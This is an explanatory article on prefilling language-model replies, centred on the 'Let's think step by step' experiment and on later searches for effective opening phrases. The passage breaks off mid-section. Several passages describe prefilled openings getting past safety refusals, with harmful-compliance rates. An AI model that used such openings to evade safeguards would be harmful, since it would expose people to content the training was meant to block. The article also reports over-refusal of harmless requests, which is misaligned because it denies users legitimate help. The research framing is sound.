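# Prefilling a language model's reply: from "Let's think step by step" to bypassed refusals

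## How the first words of a reply shape the rest

Prefilling means writing the first words of a language model's reply and letting the model continue from there. The prefill can be a single word or several sentences. Programmers use prefills to get answers in a fixed format. Researchers found in 2022 that models answer reasoning problems correctly more often when the reply opens with "Let's think step by step". Others found soon afterwards that a well-chosen opening can also get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise have refused. Whether these similar findings have the same cause depends on how a language model produces text.

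### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training such models that the model predicts the next token from the previous ones, and repeating this step produces a completion. For each prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then picks one. It can take the most probable token each time or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the model makes its next prediction from the lengthened text.

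Write $x$ for everything that comes before the reply, and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first token of a two-token reply, and 0.4 to the second given the first, the whole reply has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The dependence of each token's probabilities on all the text before it is called conditioning.

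Every factor after the first is conditioned on the first token, $y_1$, and none is conditioned on the last. The model cannot delete earlier tokens, so after a bad start it can at best write a correction later, and that correction is still conditioned on the bad start. The formula is also the same whether the model produced $y_1$ or somebody typed it in.

### A chat is a single text

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* explains that software joins the messages end to end, with special markers to show where each turn starts and ends. The markers differ between models, even two built on the same original, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. To get a reply, the software ends the text with the marker that opens the assistant turn, the part reserved for the model's reply.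 Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead.

Even a base model, trained only to predict text, can act as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, which is to give the model a transcript of a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let it complete the assistant's next turn. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021. They began the transcript with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was always helpful, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation.

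To prefill a reply, the programmer puts its first words after the marker that opens the assistant turn and leaves the turn open, so the model continues from those words. In the example in LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the user asks who won the World Cup in 2022, the prefill is "Argentina", and the model returns the rest of the sentence, " won the FIFA World Cup in 2022." In an older example, from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the prefill ends with "it would be green because", so Claude only has to supply the reason.

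Prefilling requires control of the assistant turn, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give its users. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can prefill its replies. Some companies also offer this option to programmers. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, for example, includes a setting that forces the model to begin its answer with the supplied text.

A model continues from prefilled text mostly because the text sits exactly where the model's own words would, between the same markers. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes the inserted text as content the model treats as previously generated.

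That is roughly true, though recent models depart from it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B replies to the same 20 prompts, some its own and some from other models, and measured how uncertain it was about each next token. The instruction-tuned version, which is further trained to follow requests, was clearly more certain after its own text. The base version and instruction-tuned models of about two billion parameters showed almost no difference. The large instruction-tuned model could often report, when asked directly, that someone had prefilled its answer.

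*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for the same ability to notice inserted text. The tests used harmless questions of taste, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. Only questions that a model always answered the same way were kept, and the inserted text argued for the other side. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text. It also sometimes returned to its usual preference. But when the insertion was the start of the answer, Claude flagged it and still went along with it in 28% of trials. The product formula still holds for these models, but the probabilities in it can shift when the preceding text is not what the model would have written.

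### Asking for an opening and supplying one

A user can also request a particular opening with an instruction such as "begin your answer with..." The instruction becomes part of $x$, the text before the reply. It may make the opening more probable, but the model still has to generate it, and can decline or write something else. Worked examples in the prompt, which show other questions answered in the desired style, are also part of $x$ and have the same limitation. A prefill fixes $y_1$, and perhaps several tokens after it, before the model makes its first prediction. The model therefore can't decline to begin that way, although it can still change course later in the reply.

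In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) asked reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, to write that chain of thought in an unusual format, such as all capitals or Spanish. Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, nearly always start their reasoning with "Okay", and the request barely changed this. The probability of that token fell from 99.89% to 99.40% in Qwen3-32B and from 99.52% to 98.48% in OLMo-3.1-32B-Think.

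The request raised the combined probability of the compliant tokens for both models on the four formats where a single token could show compliance, but that probability never reached 0.25%. Worked examples helped somewhat, lifting average compliance in a third model, GLM-5.2, from 50.0% to 64.4%, while OLMo's stayed low. Prefilling just the first token of a compliant text raised compliance substantially, and prefilling more tokens raised it a little further. Prefilling made comparatively little difference when the request was to avoid a particular word, presumably because the model can break that rule at any point in the reply.

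The contrast is less stark in multiple-choice tests. These are commonly scored by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its first token. This method is unreliable when the model was about to write a sentence, because "A" may only be the start of "A possible answer could be C". Cappelletti and colleagues separately tested an instruction in the prompt and a prefill that announces an answer, using eight models and 14 benchmarks. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% with neither, 70.2% with the instruction and 72.1% with the prefill. The instruction lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's score from 65.1% to 58.1%, while the prefill alone raised it to 66.0%.

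Prefilling did not always work better than the instruction. On a reading test, Phi-4-14B scored 77.5% with the instruction and 73.4% with the prefill. A large gain like Gemma's probably has little to do with knowledge. The prefill puts the model at a point where the next token has to be an answer, so the test measures what it was meant to.

### The sum over openings

How much can an opening matter to whether the answer is right? Sort all possible replies by their opening $c$, for instance by their first two tokens. Every reply falls into exactly one group, so the chance of a correct answer is a weighted sum:

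$$p(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\; p(\text{correct} \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model opens its reply with $c$. The second is the probability that a reply with that opening is correct.

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of a model's replies to a problem open with reasoning and are right 80% of the time, while the other 90% open with an answer and are right 15% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.215, or 21.5%. Prefilling the reasoning opening raises its share of replies from 10% to 100%, so accuracy rises to 80% without any change to the model's parameters. Prefilling the other opening would instead lower accuracy to 15%.

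When the figures are averages over many problems, the step from 21.5% to 80% assumes that the problems on which the model opens with reasoning are no easier than the rest. They may be easier, in which case forcing the same opening onto hard problems would give less than 80%. Only an experiment can settle this, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports one. The paper uses the same split between the probability of an opening and the probability of what follows, and defines prefilling as fixing the opening to study what follows.

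They mainly studied the base model Olmo-3-7B, which correctly answered 42% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Half of its correct answers began with one token, a full stop followed by two line breaks, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. It follows that about 29% of replies began this way, and that about 72% of those were correct, compared with about 30% of the rest. The researchers then made every reply begin with that token and the word "Okay", which nearly always follows it anyway. Accuracy rose to 78%, so the opening was not just a sign that a problem was easy.

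Longer replies alone do not explain the gain. The average reply grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings led to replies roughly twice that length and scored below the model with no prefill.

A version of Olmo trained with reinforcement learning, which here rewarded correct answers, scored 75%, slightly less than the base model with its two supplied tokens. Wang and colleagues compared the predictions of the base and trained models token by token and found that they differed most at the first two positions and stayed close after that. The training had mostly shifted probability towards good openings, whereas a prefill puts all of the probability on one opening.

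Position matters as well as wording. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a reply, accuracy was 69% to 71%. Inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth gave 23% to 30%, worse than the 38% without an insertion in that experiment.

The effect of a reply's opening seems to depend more on the text that followed that opening in training than on its meaning. There is nothing thoughtful about a full stop and "Okay", but "Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written examples of reasoning in the later part of Olmo's training data. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and trained the model again. Replies prefilled with "Chicken" in place of "Okay" scored 2.4% on MATH-500 after training on the unedited sample and 37.2% after training on the edited one, about level with "Okay".

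The sum also implies that fixing the opening can help only when some openings lead to better results than others, and often the differences are small. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that models heavily favor a few first tokens, even though unlikely ones lead to correct answers nearly as often. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that a generic prefill did not help models recall facts in answer to open-ended questions, which makes sense because such a prefill contains no information about the answer. Wang and colleagues found that none of the openings they tried was effective for the base model Llama-3.1-8B.

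### How models learn to refuse

Base models seldom refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful requests. The base version gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the version with safety training never did. Safety training usually has two stages. In instruction tuning, developers collect requests paired with good replies and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of those replies more probable, given the request and the tokens before it. For harmful requests, the good reply is a refusal. In the second stage, training on human preferences, the model writes its own replies, and the training makes the kind people prefer more probable and harmful ones less probable. Refusals learned this way tend to open with the same few words, which matters a great deal for prefilling.

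Even a little of this training has a large effect. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and only 256 refusals, each made up of a stock apology and a reason. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 2% of harmful requests. But it also over-refused, meaning that it rejected harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It complied with only about 40% of these, and would not explain how to blow up a balloon. When the researchers cut the apology from the training examples and kept the reason, compliance rose to between 60% and 71% for the harmless requests and stayed at 6% or below for the harmful ones.

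The sum over openings applies to harmful replies as well as correct ones. Wang and colleagues tested their Olmo base model on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar. An apologetic opening led it to refuse both kinds. The model gave harmful replies to 0.2% of the unsafe requests with the two-token opening that had helped in mathematics, and to 42.4% with a different two-token opening.

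## The 2022 "Let's think step by step" experiment

In 2022 five researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google Research started a language model's answers with "Let's think step by step", and it scored 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems, compared with 17.7% when it had to answer at once. Their paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), used the same sentence for every task. The method was "zero-shot", meaning that the model was given no worked examples. People had noticed about two years earlier that GPT-3 does better when it writes out its steps, and some of the first to notice were playing a game.

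### Arithmetic in a text adventure

In AI Dungeon, a text adventure, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. By mid-July 2020, paying players could use a version called Dragon, based on OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Gwern (2021), in *NN Inner Monologue*, these players and early users of OpenAI's own interface found that the model failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. They could often get the right answer by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

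Some of the evidence survives as screenshots. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists three anonymous items from the image board 4chan in 2020, including arithmetic worked out in a scene with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. It also lists two posts from 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid, one about teaching GPT-3 to check candidate answers in a loop.

The next day, Kaj_Sotala (2020) passed on one such report in *Collection of GPT-3 results*, but found it hard to believe and warned that it could be fake. An anonymous poster on an image board claimed that when a player asked an AI Dungeon character wearing fake wolf ears to explain formal logic, she used the ears as her example.

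A comment under Kaj_Sotala's list describes what the model did without steps. A player gave it three solved equations and then four new ones, which it answered straight away. It got two of the four wrong, including 101 + 10x = 121, for which it gave x = 10 instead of 2. The true success rate was probably lower, because the player had also been pressing the "redo" button after some wrong answers.

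Another player, oceaninthemiddleofanisland, reported that breaking a problem into smaller steps helped with logic and simple equations, and that adding a second character who interrupted with criticism also helped. The player reasoned that a single narrator tends to stay consistent with what is already on the page, so one misreading spoils everything after it. This is a fair description of how a language model conditions on earlier text, though the player had only the game as evidence.

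EleutherAI, a research group, later tested the idea quantitatively, using nested functions of increasing depth. GPT-3 evaluated them much more reliably when the researchers split the problem up. Often the model got a single step wrong and carried the mistake through to the final answer.

Gwern offers a toy model of why steps matter so much. If a problem takes $n$ steps and the language model gets each one right with probability $P$, it gets them all right with probability $P^n$. Over five steps, raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct solution from 59% to 95%. Writing the steps down raises $P$ by turning one hard prediction into several easier ones.

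Gwern guesses that GPT-3 didn't write down its steps without the added phrase because people rarely show all their working, so a model trained to imitate their text usually tries to produce the answer immediately. In terms of the sum over openings, replies that opened with reasoning were often right but had low probability.

### Worked examples, and who deserves the credit

Academic researchers took a different approach to the same problem. Kojima and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that Rajani and colleagues trained a model in 2019 to write out its reasoning on commonsense questions. Nye and colleagues similarly trained a model to write out the steps of computations, in a format they called a scratchpad. They also tried using worked examples instead of training, but the results were worse.

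Reynolds and McDonell suggested in 2021 that the line "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" would help with a simple arithmetic problem. They didn't measure how much it helped across tasks.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting. The worked examples in a prompt had typically paired each question with a bare answer. Wei and colleagues added the steps to each answer, and the model imitated the steps along with the format. The accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

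An undated guide, *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, applies the same trick to business judgments. Each example in the prompt describes a product, gives a line labelled "Reasoning:", and then says whether the product suits startups. The prompt ends after the last "Reasoning:", so GPT-3 must write a reason before its answer. For a suite of legal compliance tools, it wrote that startups are small and have no legal department, and it gave "No" a probability of 88%.

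Gwern credits the players of July 2020 with discovering the technique and says that EleutherAI and several academic groups "rediscovered" it afterwards. The Atlantic ran Reisner's account in 2026 under the headline *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. The players have a good claim to being the first to notice that GPT-3, with no further training, would reason in steps if the text around it called for steps. But "invented AI reasoning" is too strong, since Rajani and colleagues had already trained a model to reason. The players also picked their best transcripts, so their screenshots don't show how often the technique worked.

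Reynolds and McDonell mentioned the AI Dungeon experiments in their paper. Kojima and colleagues cited Reynolds and McDonell but none of the players. Kojima's team added a one-sentence prompt that needed no examples or tailoring to the task, and measured its effect against proper baselines.

### A template that begins the answer

The main model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. It took a piece of text and returned a continuation, with no separate turns for user and assistant. Kojima and colleagues marked the turns themselves with the template "Q: [question] A: [trigger]". The trigger, "Let's think step by step", comes after the "A:", where the model's answer would otherwise start, so it is effectively a prefill.

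The "Q:" and "A:" labels marked where the question and answer began, as special markers do in later chat models, but less reliably. With most of the other models, the researchers had to stop the output whenever "Q:" appeared, because the model would otherwise make up more questions and answer them.

Each problem took two calls to the model. Write $x'$ for the template filled in with the question and the trigger. The first call produces the reasoning $z$ one token at a time, always taking the most probable token:

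$$z_i = \arg\max_{v}\; p(v \mid x', z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $\arg\max$ picks the token with the highest probability. The second call joins $x'$, the reasoning $z$ and a second opening $a$, such as "Therefore, the answer is", and continues from there:

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_{v}\; p(v \mid x', z, a, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{j-1})$$

In one problem from the experiment, a spaceship travels 0.5 light-years from Earth to Planet X, 0.1 from there to Planet Y, and 0.1 back to Earth, and the model has to find the total distance. The first call sends the question, followed by "A: Let's think step by step." The model goes through the three legs and adds them up to 0.7. The second call sends all of that text back, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model continues with "0.7 light-years". A small program keeps the first number it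 finds, 0.7, and marks it correct.

Reasoning can end in many ways, so the second opening is there to put the answer, a number or a letter, in a predictable place for a scoring program. Its wording varied with the task, and for multiple-choice questions it was "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is".

The second call does not correct errors made in the first. In another problem, Victor uses 0.625 of a scoop of brown sugar and 0.25 of a scoop of white sugar, and the question is how much more brown sugar he used. The model began its reasoning by stating that the two amounts were the same. The second call then produced the answer that follows from that statement, zero, instead of the correct answer, 0.375.

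The reasoning was short by later standards. Most models were limited to 128 new tokens per call and PaLM to 256, whereas Olmo's replies ran to thousands.

The baseline was also a prefill. In the "zero-shot" condition, the answer slot began with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which left no room for working, so the 17.7% is text-davinci-002's score when it had to answer immediately. It might have scored higher with an empty answer slot. In the notation of the sum over openings, the experiment compares $p(\text{correct} \mid x, c)$ for two choices of the opening $c$, and neither value is the model's accuracy when it picks its own opening.

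### Results on twelve datasets

Kojima and colleagues tested 12 datasets, most of them with two versions of the phrase that extracts the answer. One version named the expected format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is", and the other was just "The answer is". The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-002 in percent.

| Dataset | Format named: answer at once | Format named: steps first | Plain: answer at once | Plain: steps first |
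|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (easy arithmetic) | 74.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| AddSub (easy arithmetic) | 72.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 22.4 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 31.9 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic in words) | 58.8 | 62.1 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
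| StrategyQA (yes-or-no, several facts) | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 67.5 | 33.6 | 61.8 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| Last Letters | 0.2 | 57.6 | – | – |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |

The big gains came on problems where each step depends on the one before. In Last Letters, the model has to join the last letters of four names. In Coin Flip, a coin starts heads up, four people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. Both are easy for a person with a pencil. SingleEq and AddSub contain problems that need only one calculation, and there the phrase made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

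Some of the large gains in the table don't reflect better reasoning, though. StrategyQA rises from 12.7% to 54.8%, but its questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score around 50%, and 12.7% presumably means that the model mostly failed to say yes or no. With the plain answer phrase "The answer is", the baseline reached 54.3%, and adding "Let's think step by step" made it slightly worse. Coin Flip has the same problem, with a gain of 79 points under one answer phrase and a more believable 34 under the other. Results on MultiArith and GSM8K hardly change with the wording of the answer phrase, so they are much better evidence.

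The model's score on CommonsenseQA fell either way. One question is where a well-used toy car would probably be found, and the expected answer is a child's room. The model got this right when it answered immediately. After "Let's think step by step," it reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and concluded that the car would be in a house, which was also one of the options. The argument is valid, but the expected answer to questions of this kind is the first association, and working through them can lead the model away from it.

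With eight ordinary examples that showed no steps, text-davinci-002 scored 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K, far below its scores with the phrase alone. With eight examples that included steps, in the style of Wei and colleagues, it scored 93.0% and 48.7%, better than with the phrase alone. Putting the phrase at the start of each of these examples' answers made no real difference on MultiArith and added about three points on GSM8K.

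But the examples had to suit the task. When the researchers used step-by-step examples from CommonsenseQA on MultiArith, accuracy was only 27.0%. Those examples end in a letter, while the answers to arithmetic problems are numbers, so the model was probably copying the examples' format more than their reasoning. On AQUA-RAT, which is also multiple-choice, the same examples gave 31.9% accuracy, nearly as high as with the phrase.

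The phrase also raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. It improved the original GPT-3 too, which was a base model not trained to follow instructions, so obedience can't fully explain the effect. The sentence looks like the start of a worked solution, so the model tends to continue with one.

### Sixteen openings

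To test whether the wording mattered, Kojima and colleagues put 16 different triggers in the same slot and ran text-davinci-002 on MultiArith with each. They classed triggers as "instructive" if they encouraged reasoning, "misleading" if they discouraged or misdirected it, and "irrelevant" if they had nothing to do with it.

| Opening | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | instructive | 78.7 |
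| First, | instructive | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | instructive | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | instructive | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | instructive | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | instructive | 70.3 |
| Let's think | instructive | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | instructive | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | instructive | 45.7 |
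| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
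| (answer at once) | baseline | 17.7 |

The bottom half of the table rules out the explanations that any extra text would have raised accuracy or that the second call was responsible. "Abrakadabra!" was tested with the same two calls, and the model could still write out its working before the answer phrase was added, but accuracy was 15.5%, slightly below the baseline. This also partly addresses the worry about the baseline, since text-davinci-002 evidently didn't reason, or reasoned badly, when it had space to do so but nothing prompted it to.

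"First," is the most informative entry. Kojima and colleagues took it from Ahn and colleagues, who used it to make a language model list a robot's actions in order. It contains no request for thought, care or logic, but it scores within a point and a half of "Let's think step by step". Kojima and colleagues say that an opening helps when its wording encourages a chain of thought, but "First," hardly does that in the ordinary sense. A simpler reading is that text after "First," usually goes on to a second thing and a third. Wang and colleagues' later experiment, which swapped "okay" for "chicken" in Olmo's training data, supports that reading.

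The meaning of the sentence still matters. "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer" contains every word of the best opening but scored 18.7%. The model may have reasoned correctly and then deliberately given a wrong answer, or its steps may have been wrong from the start, and the accuracy figure can't distinguish the two. "By using the fact that the earth is round," roughly halved the baseline score, presumably because the model tried to use the fact.

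The order at the top of the table means much less. MultiArith has 600 problems, so the gap between "Let's think step by step" and "First," is about eight problems. The test also covered only one model and one dataset. The researchers ran the seven misleading and irrelevant openings in August 2022, some months after the rest, through a commercial service whose workings they could not inspect. That is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 25 points between the worst instructive opening and the best of the others. The test does not show that "Let's think step by step" is the best possible opening. Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better ones automatically, which other researchers soon tried to do.

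A deeper uncertainty is that the companies had not published their training data. If text-davinci-002 had been trained on thousands of solutions that began with something like "Let's think step by step", the sentence might be more of a cue for a learned pattern than a general aid to reasoning. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but reply that the phrase helped several large models from two companies, on many kinds of task, and that the published description of OpenAI's instruction tuning mentions no special effort on multi-step reasoning. This is a good argument that the models had not simply memorized answers, but a weaker one that the phrase was not a learned cue, because all of these models were trained on large collections of web text, where worked solutions are common and many open in similar ways.

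### Small models gained nothing

The 17 models ranged from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters. When they had to answer immediately, the larger ones did barely better on MultiArith and GSM8K than the smaller ones. With the phrase "Let's think step by step," accuracy rose sharply with size in the GPT-3 and PaLM families. Kojima and colleagues found that the phrase didn't help the small models. Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern with worked examples.

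Gwern's toy model accounts for this fairly well. If a small model gets each step right 60% of the time, it gets five in a row right about 8% of the time, even if it writes them down. A larger model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets all five right 77% of the time. Modest improvements on each step are nearly invisible when the model answers immediately, but they compound into large ones over a chain of steps.

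Gwern put the threshold at roughly 80 billion parameters, which was reasonable for the models of the time but has not held up as a rule about size. The Olmo base model that gained so much from a two-token prefill has only 7 billion parameters, and its test problems were harder than MultiArith's. Training data probably explains the difference. The small GPT-3 models were trained only on whatever step-by-step solutions were on the web. By 2023, as Gwern notes, developers routinely trained models on such solutions, and Olmo's training data included a great many machine-written ones. A small model can apparently learn to carry out steps if it is trained on enough examples.

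### How the reasoning went wrong

Kojima and colleagues also read a random sample of text-davinci-002's answers. On MultiArith, the model sometimes reached the right result and then added unnecessary steps that made the answer wrong. The prefill started the reasoning but gave no instruction about when to stop. At other times the model only restated the question, so the prefill made a chain of thought more likely but did not guarantee one. Wei and colleagues' worked examples produced different mistakes, mostly on problems that combine three numbers, such as (3 + 2) × 4.

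On CommonsenseQA the model often chose more than one option. Asked what is necessary for getting in shape, it recommended exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep, and then chose B, C and D. The scoring program marked this correct because it takes the first letter it finds, and B was the right answer.

Many of the chains that ended in a wrong choice were sensible, and Kojima and colleagues took this as a sign that the phrase improves commonsense reasoning even where the score doesn't show it. This generous interpretation assumes that the written steps produced the answer, which later research has given reasons to doubt. A researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) agreed that reasoning models get better results by writing out a chain of thought, but said that the text need not reflect what goes on inside the model and that much of it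 can be removed.

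## Searching for better opening phrases

Kojima and colleagues wrote their sixteen openings by hand. Within months, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had automated the search. They began with solutions that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step", and threw away those with wrong answers. They then looked for the opening $c$, beginning with "Let's", that made the remaining solutions most probable:

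$$c^* = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{(x,\,z)} \log p(z \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is a question and $z$ is the model's earlier solution to it. The highest-scoring phrase was "Let's work this out in a step by step way", followed by a few words about being sure of the right answer. With it, text-davinci-002 scored 82.0% on MultiArith, 3.3 points more than with the original phrase (about 20 more of the 600 problems), and 43.0% on GSM8K, 2.3 points more (about 30 more of the 1,319 problems). The search was unlikely to find anything very different, because it favored openings that made the original phrase's solutions more likely, and a close paraphrase does that well.

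### One model proposes and another scores

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched directly for phrases that improve accuracy. One model, the optimizer, writes candidate phrases. Another, the scorer, solves problems with each phrase in place, and the phrase's score is the share of problems solved correctly. In the main experiment, the scorer was Google's base model PaLM 2-L, and the optimizer was its instruction-tuned version.

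Each round starts with a prompt to the optimizer that lists the twenty best phrases so far with their scores, from worst to best. The prompt also includes three sample problems with their answers, and a placeholder that shows where the phrase will go. It ends by asking for a new phrase that scores as high as possible. The optimizer answers eight times, with some randomness, and so produces up to eight new phrases. The scorer tries each one on the same 260 or so problems from GSM8K's training set. The new phrases and their scores then join the list for the next round. Neither model's parameters change, so the optimizer works only from the list and the sample problems.

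One run started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5%. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% in round 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% in round 6. The next hundred or so rounds added two points, with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scoring 80.2% in round 107.

The search depended on feedback. When the researchers asked for 50 phrases at once, without giving any scores, none beat the starting phrase. With feedback, the search had found "Let's do the math!" within six rounds and at most 48 attempts.

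The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K's test problems. The last four phrases come from the search, each from a different optimizer. The second scorer, text-bison, is an instruction-tuned model from the same family as PaLM 2-L.

| Phrase | PaLM 2-L, phrase at start of answer | text-bison, phrase before question |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8 | 59.1 |
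| Let's work this out in a step by step way… | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking… | 74.5 | – |
| A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach… | 78.5 | – |
| Break this down. | 79.9 | – |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 | – |

The phrase was a prefill for PaLM 2-L, placed straight after "A:", but part of the question for text-bison. "Let's think step by step" added 37.8 points for PaLM 2-L and 7.6 for text-bison. The difference may not be due to prefilling, because the models also differed. Text-bison already scored 56.8% with no phrase, presumably because it had been trained to show some working unasked, and this left less room for any phrase to raise its score. Isolating the effect of position would require testing the same phrase in both places on one model.

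The search also produced a smaller gain for text-bison. Its best phrase, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", was placed at the end of the question and scored 68.5%, about four points above the original.

### Small changes in wording

The "deep breath" phrase scored only 0.3 points higher than "Break this down.", a difference of about four problems. That is weak evidence that the deep breath itself helped.

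Other small changes in wording also had large effects. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but a combination of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored only 49.4%. Chance accounts for a point or two on 1,319 test problems, so the 22-point gap between the first and last phrases is real. The word "together" alone doesn't explain the low score, since "Let's solve the problem" scored about the same without it (60.8%). Yang and colleagues give no cause, but they treat this sensitivity as a hazard of the search and one reason to test several phrases in every round.

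A phrase that works well for one model can work poorly for another. The sentence Zhou and colleagues found did better than "Let's think step by step" on text-davinci-002 and slightly better on text-bison, but 13 points worse on PaLM 2-L.

In another run, PaLM 2-L searched for phrases to open its own replies, and those it found read like the beginnings of sentences. "The answer is" scored 33.3% on the training problems, about the same as no phrase, while "Here you go:" scored 61.3% and "Let's do it:" scored 75.1%. "Let's do it:" doesn't mention steps or care, so its success supports the simple reading of "First," in Kojima and colleagues' list, that an opening helps if a worked solution usually follows it.

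"Take a deep breath" also outperformed "Let's think step by step" on mathematics problems outside GSM8K. On PaLM 2-L it scored 95.3% on MultiArith, compared with 85.7%, and it led by about nine points on a set of algebra questions. Yang and colleagues also used 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which mixes logic, language and general knowledge. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" did worse than using no phrase on ten of them. It raised accuracy on multi-step arithmetic from 3.6% to 45.2%, but lowered it from 82.4% to 54.4% on a task that involved picking a film similar to a given set.

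For the film task, one search found "The best film:", which scored 88.4%. With this opening, the model answers without reasoning first, and reasoning is apparently unnecessary for this task. For questions about a table of penguins, the search selected "Here is my new text:", which looks like a leftover from the optimizer's instructions but still scored higher than both the empty phrase and "Let's think step by step".

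The search could also overfit its few practice problems. In one task, seven people swap balls and the model has to identify who ends up with which ball. The winning phrase listed who had three of the balls and added that "they are all happy with their new balls". It scored 32% on the practice problems and 16.5% on the rest, where "Let's think step by step" scored 61.5%.

### Reasoning with no phrase at all

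If an opening works by leading into a worked solution, we should be able to find such openings among the model's own less likely first tokens. Two of Yang's co-authors, Wang and Zhou (2024), tried this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. They gave base models only a question followed by "A:", then started a separate reply from each of the ten most probable first tokens. Each reply continued with the most probable token at every step. The procedure then had to choose one of the ten replies.

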